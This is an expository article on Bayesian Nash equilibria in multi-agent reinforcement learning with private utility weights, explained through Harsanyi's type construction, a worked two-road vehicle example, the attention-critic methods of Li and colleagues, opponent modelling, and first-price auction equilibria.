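# Bayesian Nash equilibria in multi-agent reinforcement learning with private utilities and decentralised execution

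## Private utilities, decentralised execution and the Bayesian Nash equilibrium

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is the software that makes decisions for, for example, a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or a trading account. In most applications the agents' interests overlap only partly, and often no agent can observe the others' exact goals. For instance, one delivery vehicle may need to arrive quickly, while another needs to drive gently because it is carrying glass.

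When agents have private utilities and each must act on its own information without exchanging messages, it is unclear what it means for the group to have learned well. The standard answer from game theory is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium (BNE), a set of policies in which no agent, whatever its private utility, can gain by changing only its own policy, given its beliefs about the others.

Researchers disagree about how much agents must know about one another's utility functions to reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Some hold that agents must observe or model these functions, and others that a shared probability distribution over them is enough. In some methods, agents update their beliefs as they act, while other methods don't use beliefs about utilities.

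### Policies, vector rewards and weight vectors

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the basic loop. Each agent receives an observation of the environment and chooses an action. The joint action changes the state of the environment, and each agent then receives a reward and a new observation. One run of the loop from start to finish is an episode. An agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions, or assigns probabilities to them, given what it has observed. Learning adjusts the policy to raise the sum of rewards over time.

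In the ordinary version the reward is a single number. Many tasks have several conflicting objectives, and the reward is then a vector with one entry per objective. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, use the example of two commuters with the same origin and destination. The train costs 5 and takes 30 units of time. A taxi costs 20 and takes 10, and the commuters split the fare if both choose it. Which option is better for a commuter depends on that commuter's utility function, which turns the vector into the single number that the commuter tries to maximise.

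The simplest utility function is a weighted sum of the objectives. The weight vector represents how much an agent cares about each objective, and its entries add up to one. Suppose a commuter puts weight w on time and 1 − w on cost, and prefers the option with the lowest weighted sum. The sum is 5 + 25w for the train, 20 − 10w for a taxi alone and 10 for a shared taxi. A commuter with w above 3/7 takes the taxi whatever the other commuter does, and one with w below 1/5 always takes the train. Between those values, the better choice depends on whether the other commuter takes the taxi, which depends on a weight the first commuter cannot see.

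Utility functions can also be nonlinear, and then it matters whether an agent applies the function before or after averaging. Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish agents that apply the function to each outcome and average the results from agents that average the outcomes first. A commuter who must never be late on any given day applies it to each outcome, while one who has a monthly travel budget and wants to be on time three days out of four applies it to the averages. With a weight vector, both procedures give the same number, since a weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums. This is one reason so much of the work on private utilities starts from weight vectors.

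A utility function is private when only its own agent knows it. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Equilibrium under Utility Heterogeneity*, regard individual utilities as the most general setting for agents with several objectives. At the other extreme, a whole team shares one reward vector and one utility function, and the problem reduces to that of a single decision-maker who chooses every agent's actions. In the paper's model, each agent's policy takes the agent's own observation and weight vector as inputs. The policy is type-conditioned, meaning that one trained network covers every weight vector the agent might have, without retraining when the weights change.

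### Training together, acting alone

A central controller could in principle make all the decisions, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, a central controller for three robots with six actions each must choose among 216 joint actions at every step, whereas three separate agents would each choose among six. In many applications, central control is also unavailable. Cars in city traffic need policies that run locally, as do search-and-rescue robots that have lost contact with their base.

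Decentralised execution means that each agent chooses its actions from its own information, without communication. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, study this setting for teams with a single common reward. Planning takes place beforehand, with a full model of the environment. During execution, each agent has only the joint plan and its own history of actions and observations. The agents share no common signal on which they could condition their actions, so the plan must already include any coordination.

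The counterpart in reinforcement learning is centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use the observations, actions and utilities of all the agents. A common design gives each agent two networks, a critic and an actor. The critic estimates how good a joint action is and may take all of this information as input. The actor is the agent's policy, and its input is limited to what the agent will have when it acts. The critic is used only during training.

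Private utilities complicate this arrangement. In a simulator, the critic can receive every agent's utility weights because the simulator draws them. If the agents belong to competing firms, the firms may refuse to supply the weights even for training. At execution, the actor must still choose actions without observing its neighbours' weights, even if the critic had them in training.

### Why the target moves

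An agent that learns alone estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next. That later value depends on the agent's own policy, which changes as it learns, so the target of its estimates changes too. Having several learners makes the problem worse. The other agents' policies help determine the next state, so to any one agent the environment seems to change as the others learn. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that treating the other agents as part of the environment is correct when their policies are frozen, but incorrect during a training run in which those policies all change at once.

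In rock-paper-scissors, if one agent drifts towards rock, the other learns to play paper, which makes scissors attractive to the first, and so on. Albrecht and colleagues plot two learners whose policies adapt to each other in this way until both settle on playing each action with equal probability. Learners are not guaranteed to settle in general. The conditions that make value estimates converge for one agent are usually not enough for several, and the convergence proofs that Albrecht and colleagues review cover restricted classes of games and mostly specific algorithms.

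Hidden utilities make other agents' changes harder to predict. Learning moves a policy towards higher utility, so an agent that knew its neighbour's weights could often work out the direction of the neighbour's next change. Without the weights, it has to wait until it observes the change. Li and colleagues describe this as an intensified form of the moving-target problem, which is fair, though the term covers two different cases. In the first, the neighbour's policy stays fixed and its weights are redrawn at random at the start of each episode. The neighbour will act differently in the same situation from one episode to the next, but the mixture of behaviours does not change, so the hidden weights only add noise that a learner can average over. The second case is harder because the policy changes as well. An unexpected action might then come from a new weight or a new policy, and the learner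 needs many episodes to tell the two apart.

### Harsanyi's construction

The economist John Harsanyi developed game theory's method for handling hidden utilities. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I*, attributed the slow progress on such games to an infinite regress of expectations. Suppose two firms compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on what it expects the second firm's payoff function to be, on what it thinks the second firm expects the first firm's payoff function to be, and so on without end. The number of expectations also grows with the number of players. In a ten-player game, each player needs 9 first-order expectations about the others' payoffs and 81 second-order expectations about the others' first-order expectations, plus those of higher orders.

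Harsanyi replaced this game with one that begins with a random draw. Chance assigns every player a type from a joint probability distribution, the prior, which all the players know. Each player sees only its own type. They then play an ordinary game with known rules, in which each player has observed only part of the initial draw. Uncertainty about what the others want becomes uncertainty about the outcome of a past random event, and the prior replaces the whole hierarchy of expectations about other players' expectations.

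In this construction, each player's beliefs must come from conditioning a common prior on that player's type. Harsanyi called such beliefs consistent, and dealt separately with games without a common prior.

A player's type is everything it knows privately when it acts. For Harsanyi's firms, this meant their costs, financial resources and whatever they had found out about their competitor. A learning agent's type is typically its weight vector and local observation. Some papers define the type more broadly. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025), which applies the BNE to groups of language models, defines it as the agent's entire local history.

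An agent forms its belief about the other agents' types by conditioning the prior on its own type. If the types are independent, its own type gives it no information about the others, so its belief is the prior over their types. If the types are correlated, the agent can infer something about the others from its own type. For example, a driver who is careful because of heavy rain can guess that other drivers are careful too.

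A player knows its type by the time it acts, so Harsanyi defined a strategy as a function from types to actions, with an action for every type the player could have. A type-conditioned policy is exactly such a function. In Garrido-Merchán's translation, the prior is the sampler that draws the hidden parameters at the start of each training episode, and an agent's type is the part of its input that no other agent receives. Harsanyi was bothered that the lottery over types seems to imply that a player exists for a moment before it knows what it wants, which he thought unrealistic for people and firms. This is literally true of a trained agent, because the designer trains the policy before the agent receives its utility weights.

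Reinhard Selten suggested another reading to Harsanyi, in which every possible type is a separate player and the lottery selects which of them play. Two vehicles with three possible weights each would make six players. This reading makes it clear why an equilibrium has to hold for each type separately, since a type that could do better by switching would be a player with a reason to deviate.

### The equilibrium condition

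Write θᵢ for the type of agent i, πᵢ for its policy, and θ₋ᵢ and π₋ᵢ for the types and policies of all the other agents. The prior p gives agent i the belief p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ). Let Uᵢ(σ; θᵢ) be the expected utility of agent i when it has type θᵢ and follows some policy σ while the others keep to π₋ᵢ. The expectation runs over the others' types, according to that belief, and over any randomness in the policies and the environment. The policies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if

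Uᵢ(πᵢ; θᵢ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ; θᵢ)

for every agent i, every type θᵢ that has positive probability, and every alternative policy σ. (With a continuum of types, the condition may fail for a set of types that has probability zero.)

The test holds the others' policies fixed but averages over their types. An agent therefore needs a policy that is best against the spread of behaviour that a neighbour's possible types produce, and it does not need to know what that neighbour will do today. Harsanyi showed in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* (1968) that the Nash equilibria of the lottery game are exactly the Bayesian equilibria of the original game.

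Garrido-Merchán gives a small example that can be checked by hand. A company can enter a market whose incumbent does not know whether the entrant is strong (probability 0.6) or weak (probability 0.4). Staying out earns the company 0. A strong entrant earns 1 if the incumbent fights and 3 if the incumbent gives way, while a weak entrant earns −2 if the incumbent fights and 2 if it gives way. The incumbent earns −1 from fighting a strong entrant, 2 from fighting a weak one, and 1 from giving way to either. If both types enter, the incumbent's expected payoff is 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 from fighting and 1 from giving way, so it gives way. The incumbent would earn more by fighting weak entrants, but it cannot tell the types apart and has to choose one action for both. Since the incumbent gives way, both types of entrant earn more by entering than by staying out, and the equilibrium condition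 holds for everyone.

In that game, the incumbent's payoff depends directly on the entrant's type. Private weight vectors are simpler in this respect, because my neighbour's weights affect my utility only through my neighbour's actions. My neighbour's observations are different, since they may contain information about the environment that is relevant to my own reward. Much of the disagreement over what agents need to know is about how far this simplification can be taken.

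Trained networks will rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so in practice researchers work with an approximate version. The deviation gain of an agent is the most it could add to its expected utility by changing its own policy alone:

Gᵢ = E[ maxσ Uᵢ(σ; θᵢ) − Uᵢ(πᵢ; θᵢ) ],

where the expectation runs over the agent's own types. At an equilibrium Gᵢ is zero for every agent. The policies form an ε-equilibrium, for some small number ε, if no agent's deviation gain exceeds ε. A stricter version asks that no single type gain more than ε. The two can be far apart, because a large gain for a rare type hardly shows in the average. Nor does a small ε guarantee that the policies resemble those of an exact equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues include a matrix game in which the approximate kind can lie far from the exact kind.

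An exact equilibrium exists only under certain conditions on the types, actions and utilities. In tasks with many steps, an agent learns about the others from their actions, so its beliefs change during play.

### Two vehicles and two roads

The following example is small enough to solve completely. Two vehicles set off at the same time, and each takes either a fast road or a safe road without communicating with the other. A vehicle alone on the fast road gets speed 1, but if both take it, both get speed 0. The safe road always gives safety 1. Each vehicle's reward vector (speed, safety) is as follows.

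| Own choice | Other takes the fast road | Other takes the safe road |
|---|---|---|
| Fast road | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Safe road | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Each of two vehicles puts weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety. The two values of w are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Each vehicle observes only its own w, but both know the distribution.

Suppose the other vehicle takes the fast road with probability p. The fast road then has expected reward w(1 − p), since it gives a reward only when it is empty, and the safe road has reward 1 − w. The fast road is at least as good when w(1 − p) ≥ 1 − w, that is, when w ≥ 1/(2 − p). So the best reply is always a threshold rule that takes the fast road if w is at least t = 1/(2 − p) and the safe road otherwise. This holds however the other vehicle chooses its road, because its choice affects the expected rewards only through p.

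Now let the other vehicle follow a threshold rule too, with threshold t. Its weight is uniform, so it takes the fast road with probability p = 1 − t, and the best reply becomes 1/(1 + t). When both vehicles use the same threshold and it is a best reply to itself, t = 1/(1 + t), or

t(1 + t) = 1.

The positive solution is t = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. If the vehicles use thresholds s and t, each a best reply to the other, then s(1 + t) = 1 and t(1 + s) = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives s = t, so there is no asymmetric equilibrium.

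One can check the condition for each type. For a vehicle with w = 0.7, the fast road is worth 0.7 × 0.618 ≈ 0.43 and the safe road 0.30, so it takes the fast road. For a vehicle with w = 0.55, the fast road is worth 0.34 and the safe road 0.45, so it takes the safe road. If it had known that the fast road was empty, it would have taken that road, which would then have been worth 0.55. At w = 0.618, both roads are worth 0.382, so the vehicle is indifferent.

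Neither vehicle randomises, but each appears to the other to take the fast road with a probability of 38 per cent. On about 15 per cent of trips, both take the fast road and get nothing. On 38 per cent, neither uses it. Before the weights are known, each vehicle's expected utility is 0.618, which happens to equal the threshold. A rule that sent both vehicles onto the fast road less often would raise their total utility, but it would not be an equilibrium, because either vehicle could gain by departing from it while the other followed it.

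The vehicles can also find the threshold by repeated best replies. Starting from t = 1, where practically nobody takes the fast road, the thresholds are 1/2, 2/3, 3/5, 5/8 and 8/13, each the best reply to the one before. The sequence alternates above and below 0.618 and converges to it, with each error roughly 0.38 times the last. The table shows how far each step is from equilibrium if both vehicles use the threshold in the left-hand column.

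| Threshold both use | Best reply | Deviation gain (average over types) | Largest gain for a single type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.021 | 0.250 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 0.004 | 0.111 |
| 3/5 | 5/8 | 0.0005 | 0.040 |
| 5/8 | 8/13 | 0.0001 | 0.016 |

The last two columns give the two versions of ε. With both thresholds at 1/2, the average gain from deviating is only about 0.02, so in a noisy experiment these strategies might be mistaken for an equilibrium. But a vehicle with w = 0.5 could double its utility, from 0.25 to 0.5, by switching to the safe road.

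This convergence is partly due to each vehicle computing its reply from the exact value of p. Vehicles that learn from experience would have to estimate p from past trips while the other vehicle was changing its threshold.

### The same roads when the weights are visible

Seeing each other's weights would solve part of the vehicles' problem. A vehicle with w below 1/2 prefers the safe road even to an empty fast road, so it never takes the fast road. If exactly one weight exceeds 1/2, which happens half the time, that vehicle takes the fast road and the other takes the safe road. If both weights are below 1/2, both vehicles take the safe road. Each of these cases has a single equilibrium, and neither vehicle ends up on a crowded road.

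In the remaining quarter of cases both weights exceed 1/2, and each vehicle does better on the fast road if the other stays off it. There are then two equilibria without randomisation, each with a different vehicle on the fast road. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each vehicle randomises so that the other is indifferent between the roads. Vehicle 1 is indifferent when w₁(1 − p₂) = 1 − w₁, so vehicle 2 must take the fast road with probability p₂ = 2 − 1/w₁. Similarly, vehicle 1 must take it with probability p₁ = 2 − 1/w₂.

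Suppose the two vehicles put weights of 0.8 and 0.6 on speed. In one pure equilibrium they get 0.8 and 0.4, and in the other 0.2 and 0.6. In the mixed equilibrium, vehicle 1 takes the fast road with probability 1/3 and vehicle 2 with probability 3/4. The vehicle that cares less about speed takes the fast road more often because its probability has to make the other vehicle indifferent between the roads, and so depends on the other vehicle's weight. Their expected payoffs are 0.2 and 0.4, the same as they would get from the safe road.

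This is the structure of the game of Chicken, which Albrecht and colleagues use to introduce the problem of equilibrium selection. Their version also has three equilibria, with expected returns of (7, 2), (2, 7) and about (4.66, 4.66). The definition of equilibrium does not determine which one the agents should play, and agents who cannot communicate have no way to agree on one when they meet. This problem did not arise on the two roads with hidden weights, because there was only one equilibrium.

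The value of disclosure therefore depends on how the vehicles choose. Suppose both have learned the convention that, when both weights exceed 1/2, the vehicle with the higher weight takes the fast road. Each then has an expected utility of 0.708, compared with 0.618 when the weights are hidden. If they instead play the mixed equilibrium in those cases, the figure drops to 0.625, barely more than with hidden weights. Two vehicles from separate training runs might do worse still. If each has learned that the other gives way, both take the fast road whenever both weights exceed 1/2, and each vehicle's expected utility falls to 0.5625, less than if neither had seen the other's weight.

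## The view that agents must see or model each other's utilities

Li and colleagues take the strictest position, that agents can reach a Bayesian Nash equilibrium only if each of them observes the others' utility functions, or models those functions and the policies they lead to.

They argue that an agent's reward depends on what everyone does, and that the other agents follow policies that each serve a private utility. An agent with no information about those utilities cannot predict the others' actions, and so cannot work out its own best policy.

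Centralised training already deals with part of this problem. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) introduced MADDPG, an algorithm that gives each agent's critic extra information about the other agents' policies. The paper treats this as a mild assumption because the information is usually available in a simulator. *Modelling the Dynamic Joint Policy of Teammates with Attention Multi-agent DDPG* (2018) makes the stronger claim that other agents' policies generally cannot be modelled without their observations and actions. Li and colleagues extend this claim to utilities. If a policy takes a weight vector as an input, the observation alone does not determine the action, and a critic that does not receive the weights is missing one of the factors that affect what happens next.

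In a variant of the two-vehicle example, the vehicles share a stretch of road with no turnings before they reach the fork. On that stretch, a critic for vehicle 1 has to estimate the utility vehicle 1 will get at the fork. Vehicle 1 has a weight of 0.7 on speed and will take the fast road, and its neighbour follows the equilibrium threshold of 0.618. Vehicle 1 will get 0.7 if the neighbour's weight is below the threshold and 0 if it is above. A critic that receives the neighbour's weight as an input can predict the correct utility on each trip. Without that input, its best estimate is the average, 0.43, which is wrong on every trip.

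While the neighbour is still learning, a critic that receives the weights can also distinguish a run of high weights from a drop in the neighbour's threshold, because it can compare the neighbour's current and earlier behaviour at the same weight.

This is a good argument for giving the critic the weights, but it doesn't show that the critic must have them. Vehicle 1 has to act without knowing its neighbour's weight either way, so its policy should be based on the average of 0.43. A critic without the weights can learn that average from enough trips if the neighbour's threshold changes slowly. Li and colleagues rely on a theorem about weights drawn uniformly at random for their stronger claim that agents cannot reach equilibrium without access to utilities or a model of them.

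### Which problems have private utilities

The claim concerns one part of a classification that Rădulescu and colleagues drew up and Li and colleagues adopt, which sorts problems by reward and utility. Agents receive the same reward vector under a team reward and different vectors under individual rewards. Under team utility, all agents share a single utility function. Under social-choice utility, agents have their own utility functions, but the designer wants to maximise some measure of collective welfare. Under individual utility, each agent pursues its own utility. The examples in the table come from Rădulescu and colleagues.

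| | Team utility | Social-choice utility | Individual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | A football team | Traffic control that takes account of both pollution and fair waiting times | Players on a joint quest in an online game, who value experience points, currency and gear differently |
| Individual reward | (ruled out) | An auction that should be fair to the bidders | Commuters with their own fares, travel times and priorities |

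Rădulescu and colleagues rule out the combination of individual rewards and team utility as unrealistic. Even if all agents have the same utility function, different reward vectors give them different utilities, and their interests may conflict. For example, two vehicles that put the same weights on their objectives still compete for the fast road. Li and colleagues, however, use this combination and classify MO-MIX under it. MO-MIX is an earlier algorithm that trains agents for a shared set of weights.

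Both papers describe individual utility as the hardest case, and Li and colleagues call it unsolved. No agent can improve its policy in isolation, because its reward also depends on other agents' policies, which serve different and possibly conflicting utilities. The problem is harder when rewards are individual too. Agents that all receive the same reward vector at least agree on which joint policies are worse on every objective, and can discard them. Rădulescu and colleagues point out that when the vectors differ, the only joint policy worth keeping for one agent may be one that another would discard.

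Giving agents different weight vectors is not enough to make their utilities private in this sense. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives teammates different weights because identical weights can limit their coordination. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xia and Herrmann (2026) let each agent learn its own weights, and adjust them according to how the resulting policy changes affect the team's later performance. The system is still evaluated with a fixed team weight vector. The individual weights serve to train the agents and give none of them a reason to deviate.

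Li and colleagues are not entirely consistent about their setting. They define the optimal joint policy as the one maximising the sum of all agents' weighted rewards, which is a social-choice objective, but their equilibrium condition and policy updates use each agent's own utility. These goals conflict in the two-road example, where the rule with the highest total utility is not an equilibrium.

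### Sharing every weight vector

The paper has two methods, both built on MADDPG. The global-preference method is for weights drawn at random, independently of everything else in the environment. It gives each agent's policy that agent's own observation oᵢ and the full list of weight vectors, W = (w₁, …, wₙ).

1. Each agent receives its observation and its weight vector, and the algorithm adds the weight vector to W.
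2. Each agent chooses an action from oᵢ and W, with some random noise so that it tries new actions.
3. The environment returns a reward vector for each agent and moves to a new state. The algorithm stores the old state, the actions, the rewards, the new state and W in a replay buffer.
4. At intervals, the algorithm draws a random batch of 128 stored steps and uses it to update every agent's critic and actor.
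5. The algorithm also keeps a slowly changing copy of each network, called a target network, and moves it 0.5 per cent of the way towards the current one.

The critics receive the global state, all actions and W. After training, the agents no longer need the critics, but they still need W, so they must send each other their weights whenever the weights change. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this violates decentralised execution, and recommend the method for robot swarms and drone formations, where communication is available.

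The method also relies on agents reporting their weights truthfully. Suppose that the two vehicles follow the convention that, when both weights exceed 1/2, the vehicle with the higher weight takes the fast road. An honest vehicle with a weight of 0.6 gets a utility of 0.6 when its neighbour's weight is lower and 0.4 when its neighbour's weight is higher, or 0.52 on average. If it reports a weight of 1, it always gets the fast road and a utility of 0.6. Drones with a single owner have no reason to lie, but competing firms do. Rădulescu and colleagues discuss the standard remedy, mechanism design, which uses payments to remove the incentive to lie. Mechanism design typically requires agents to state their preferences exactly and the planner to find optimal or near-optimal policies.

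Agents can also share less than their whole utility function. In *Preference Communication in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2021), two agents took turns as leader and follower. The leader announced a preference over its own actions, and the follower responded. Neither learned the other's utility function. Agents that were trying to cooperate converged faster with these messages than without them. Self-interested agents sometimes cycled through several policies, which can be the best outcome for both. In one example, both players get the vector (10, 2) from one joint action and (2, 10) from another, and each player's utility is the product of its two average rewards. Repeating either joint action gives each player a utility of 20, while alternating between them gives average rewards of 6 and 6 and a utility of 36.

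### The agent-attention method

The second method, AA-MAMORL (agent-attention multi-agent multi-objective reinforcement learning), needs no messages. It assumes that an agent's weights are a function of its observation, wᵢ = gᵢ(oᵢ), so the agent's policy uses only local information. Li and colleagues give the example of someone buying a train ticket, who cares most about punctuality when time is short and about price when booking well ahead. The critic accounts for the other agents' weights during training.

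For each agent, the critic concatenates the observation, action and weight vector into [oᵢ; aᵢ; wᵢ]. A linear layer specific to that agent maps the result to a 128-dimensional embedding xᵢ, so agents with different sensors or actions get embeddings of the same length.

The critic then calculates how much each agent should count in the value estimate for agent i. Three learned matrices, which all agents share, turn each embedding xⱼ into a query qⱼ, a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The attention weight of agent j in the estimate for agent i is

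αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √d),

where d is the length of the keys and the sum runs over all agents, including i. These attention weights are separate from the utility weights. They are positive and add up to one. For example, if the scaled products for three agents are 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Next, the critic forms the weighted sum zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. It does this eight times in parallel with separate matrices, so that each sum can capture different relations between the agents. It joins the eight results and passes them through further shared layers. An output layer specific to agent i then produces Qᵢ, a vector whose entries estimate the total future reward on each objective.

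In *Actor-Attention-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Iqbal and Sha (2018) had already built an attention critic for agents with individual rewards. They reasoned that a football defender needs to watch nearby attackers and the player with the ball, but rarely the opposing goalkeeper. Their critic embeds observations and actions and outputs a single number for each agent. Li and colleagues' critic also embeds the utility weights, and it outputs a vector instead.

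The vector is useful because the utility weights change from step to step. A critic trained on weighted sums would have to learn a new target each time the weights changed. A vector critic estimates speed and safety separately, and the algorithm then applies the current weights. This works because the utility is linear. If an agent applies a nonlinear function to each outcome, expected rewards are not enough to calculate its expected utility.

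### How the critic and the actor learn

The critic learns by comparing its estimate with a slightly better-informed one, the target

yᵢ = rᵢ + γQ′ᵢ(s′, a′₁, …, a′ₙ, W′).

Here rᵢ is the reward vector that agent i just received, and s′ and W′ are the new state and utility weights. The other agents' next actions come from their target policies. Q′ᵢ is the target copy of the critic, and γ = 0.99 discounts later rewards. Training reduces the temporal-difference loss, which is the average of ‖Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ, W) − yᵢ‖². The global-preference method uses the same loss but keeps W unchanged in the target.

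Agent i's own next action, a′ᵢ, comes from generalised policy improvement. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced this technique for a single agent that has several policies and an estimate of each one's value. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of these policies. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) states the guarantee that, for any new weight vector, the combined policy does at least as well as every policy in the set.

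Li and colleagues generate the alternatives by giving the actor random substitutes for agent i's weight vector, with 32 candidates in their implementation. The critic evaluates each proposed action, and the algorithm keeps the best one under the agent's true weights. Suppose the true weights are 0.7 on speed and 0.3 on safety. Given these weights, the actor proposes an action with estimated rewards (0.5, 0.4), worth 0.47. Given the substitute weights (0.9, 0.1), it proposes one with rewards (0.8, 0.1), worth 0.59 under the true weights. The algorithm uses the second action in the target, so a good action found for one set of weights also helps with others. The single-agent guarantee applies here only while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

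This procedure works only if the actor takes a weight vector as input. In the equations for AA-MAMORL, the actor receives only the observation, so substituting other weights would not change its output. However, the implementation details in Li and colleagues' appendix list the agent's own weight vector as a second input.

The actor's parameters follow the gradient

∇Jᵢ = E[ ∇log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ) · wᵢᵀQᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ, W) ].

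The term wᵢᵀQᵢ is the sum of the critic's estimates, weighted by agent i's own utility weights. Actions with a higher sum become more likely relative to other actions, so each agent improves its own utility. The other agents' weights influence the update only through the critic's estimates. In the global-preference method, the policy in this formula also takes W as an input.

For continuous actions, the algorithm instead changes agent i's action in the direction that raises wᵢᵀQᵢ. It takes the other agents' actions from the replay buffer, which holds up to 500,000 past steps. Iqbal and Sha criticised MADDPG for the same practice, because agents may then fail to coordinate with one another's current policies. Their own algorithm samples all actions from the agents' current policies. An agent whose policy is best against its neighbours' past behaviour may still gain by deviating against their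 present policies, in which case the policies are not in equilibrium.

### What the agents have in training and in execution

The table compares the information that the two methods use.

| | Global-preference method | AA-MAMORL |
|---|---|---|
| Critic (training only) | Global state, all actions, all weight vectors | All observations, actions and weight vectors |
| Actor (training and execution) | Own observation, all weight vectors | Own observation, and own weights, which follow from it |
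| Messages during execution | Every agent's weight vector | None |

AA-MAMORL requires agents to see or model each other's utilities only during training. During execution, no agent receives another's weights or calculates a belief about them. Agent i cannot work out agent j's weights from the rule gⱼ either, because agent j's observation is also private. Li and colleagues describe the result as an implicit joint belief. In practice, each agent follows a fixed policy that suits the mixture of neighbours' weights it met in training.

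The attention critic also does not depend on the link between weights and observations. An actor that takes its own weight vector as an input, as in the appendix, could train in the same way with randomly drawn weights. It would then have a type-conditioned policy and need no messages, even in the case where Li and colleagues prescribe sharing all the weights.

Both methods need a trainer with access to every agent's utility. If competing owners refuse that access, an agent can only learn about the others by observing them.

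### Learning about opponents from their behaviour

Research on this problem predates the attention critic. In *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020) trained pairs of agents on five small matrix games. Each agent could observe the other's actions and reward vectors but not the other's utility function. Each agent applied a nonlinear utility function to its average rewards.

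In the paper's simplest form of opponent modelling, an agent records how often its opponent takes each action over a window of 100 interactions and treats these frequencies as the opponent's policy. It then chooses its own policy to maximise its utility against that estimate.

A more ambitious form also predicts how the opponent will learn. The agent estimates the opponent's policy at successive times and fits a Gaussian process to the changes. This model predicts the next change from both agents' current policies, so the agent can account for how its own behaviour will affect what the opponent learns.

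Three of the games have Nash equilibria. Agents with full access to each other's utility functions and policies reached one about 98 to 99 per cent of the time. Agents that used the Gaussian process instead behaved very similarly, which suggests that a model built from observation can replace access to the utility function, at least in games this small. But agents with no opponent model also generally reached an equilibrium in these games.

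The modelling did change which equilibrium the agents reached. One game has two equilibria, with utilities of 17 and 4 in one and 13 and 6 in the other. When only one agent modelled its opponent, the outcomes shifted towards that agent's preferred equilibrium. An agent may therefore benefit from learning about its opponent, even if the pair would reach an equilibrium anyway.

The other two games have no Nash equilibrium, which can happen when agents apply nonlinear utility functions to average rewards. In these games, two agents using the same version of the Gaussian-process method settled close to a correlated equilibrium, an outcome in which no agent gains by departing from the action that a shared signal recommends, even though they had no such signal. Agents that only counted actions did not find these compromises.

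In all five games, each agent kept the same utility function, so these are ordinary Nash equilibria, not Bayesian ones. If utilities were redrawn before every interaction, action counts would measure how often the opponent takes each action on average over its possible utilities, rather than track one particular opponent. In the two-road example, that frequency is p, the probability that the other vehicle takes the fast road. A vehicle can calculate its best reply from p and its own weight, without modelling the other vehicle's utility.

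## The view that a shared prior over utilities is enough

The opposing view is that agents with a shared prior do not need to learn what the others want. The equilibrium condition averages over a neighbour's possible types and does not contain its actual utility function, so each agent can find a policy that does well against the distribution of types.

Garrido-Merchán describes this in reinforcement learning terms. An agent that trains with a population of partners learns to respond to the mixture of their behaviour rather than to any individual partner.

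### Training against the prior

The training recipe is short.

1. Draw a type for every agent from the prior.
2. Give each policy its own agent's type and observation, and nothing about the others' types.
3. Play the episode and record each agent's utility.
4. Change each policy slightly in the direction that raises its agent's average utility over many such episodes.
5. Repeat with new types.

On the two roads, step 4 can be worked out exactly. Suppose a vehicle takes the fast road when its weight on speed is at least t, and the other vehicle uses the threshold s. The fast road is then empty with probability s. The first vehicle's average utility over its own possible weights is

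U(t, s) = s ∫ₜ¹ w dw + ∫₀ᵗ (1 − w) dw,

and the derivative with respect to t is 1 − t(1 + s). Let both vehicles start with a threshold of 1/2 and move by half the derivative at each step. Their thresholds are then 0.625, 0.617 and 0.618, which is already the equilibrium to three decimals. Neither vehicle's update uses the other's weight.

Step 4 increases an average over the agent's own types, but the equilibrium condition has to hold for each type. A policy that maximises the average also meets this condition, because a type-conditioned policy can choose a different action for each type. If training stops short of the optimum, a rare type may be left with a poor action.

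Auctions are the best-tested case. A bidder's private utility is its valuation, the amount of money an item is worth to it. One can treat the reward as a vector with two entries, the item and the money paid, and the valuation as the rate at which the bidder trades one for the other. A rival's valuation affects the bidder only through the rival's bid, just as a neighbour's weights matter only through the neighbour's actions. Economists have derived exact equilibria for some auctions, so researchers can measure how far a trained policy is from equilibrium.

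### The equilibrium of a first-price auction

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid without seeing the others. The highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Bidding one's full valuation never makes a profit, and bidding less increases the profit from winning but makes winning less likely.

Suppose there are two bidders whose valuations are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and both use the same increasing bid function β. A bidder with valuation v can imitate a bidder with any other valuation z by bidding β(z). It then wins if its rival's valuation is below z, which has probability z, so its expected utility is

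z (v − β(z)).

At an equilibrium the bidder must do best by bidding according to its true valuation, so the derivative with respect to z must be zero at z = v:

v − β(v) − vβ′(v) = 0.

The last two terms are minus the derivative of vβ(v). Hence the derivative of vβ(v) is v, and integrating from 0 gives vβ(v) = v²/2, or

β(v) = v/2.

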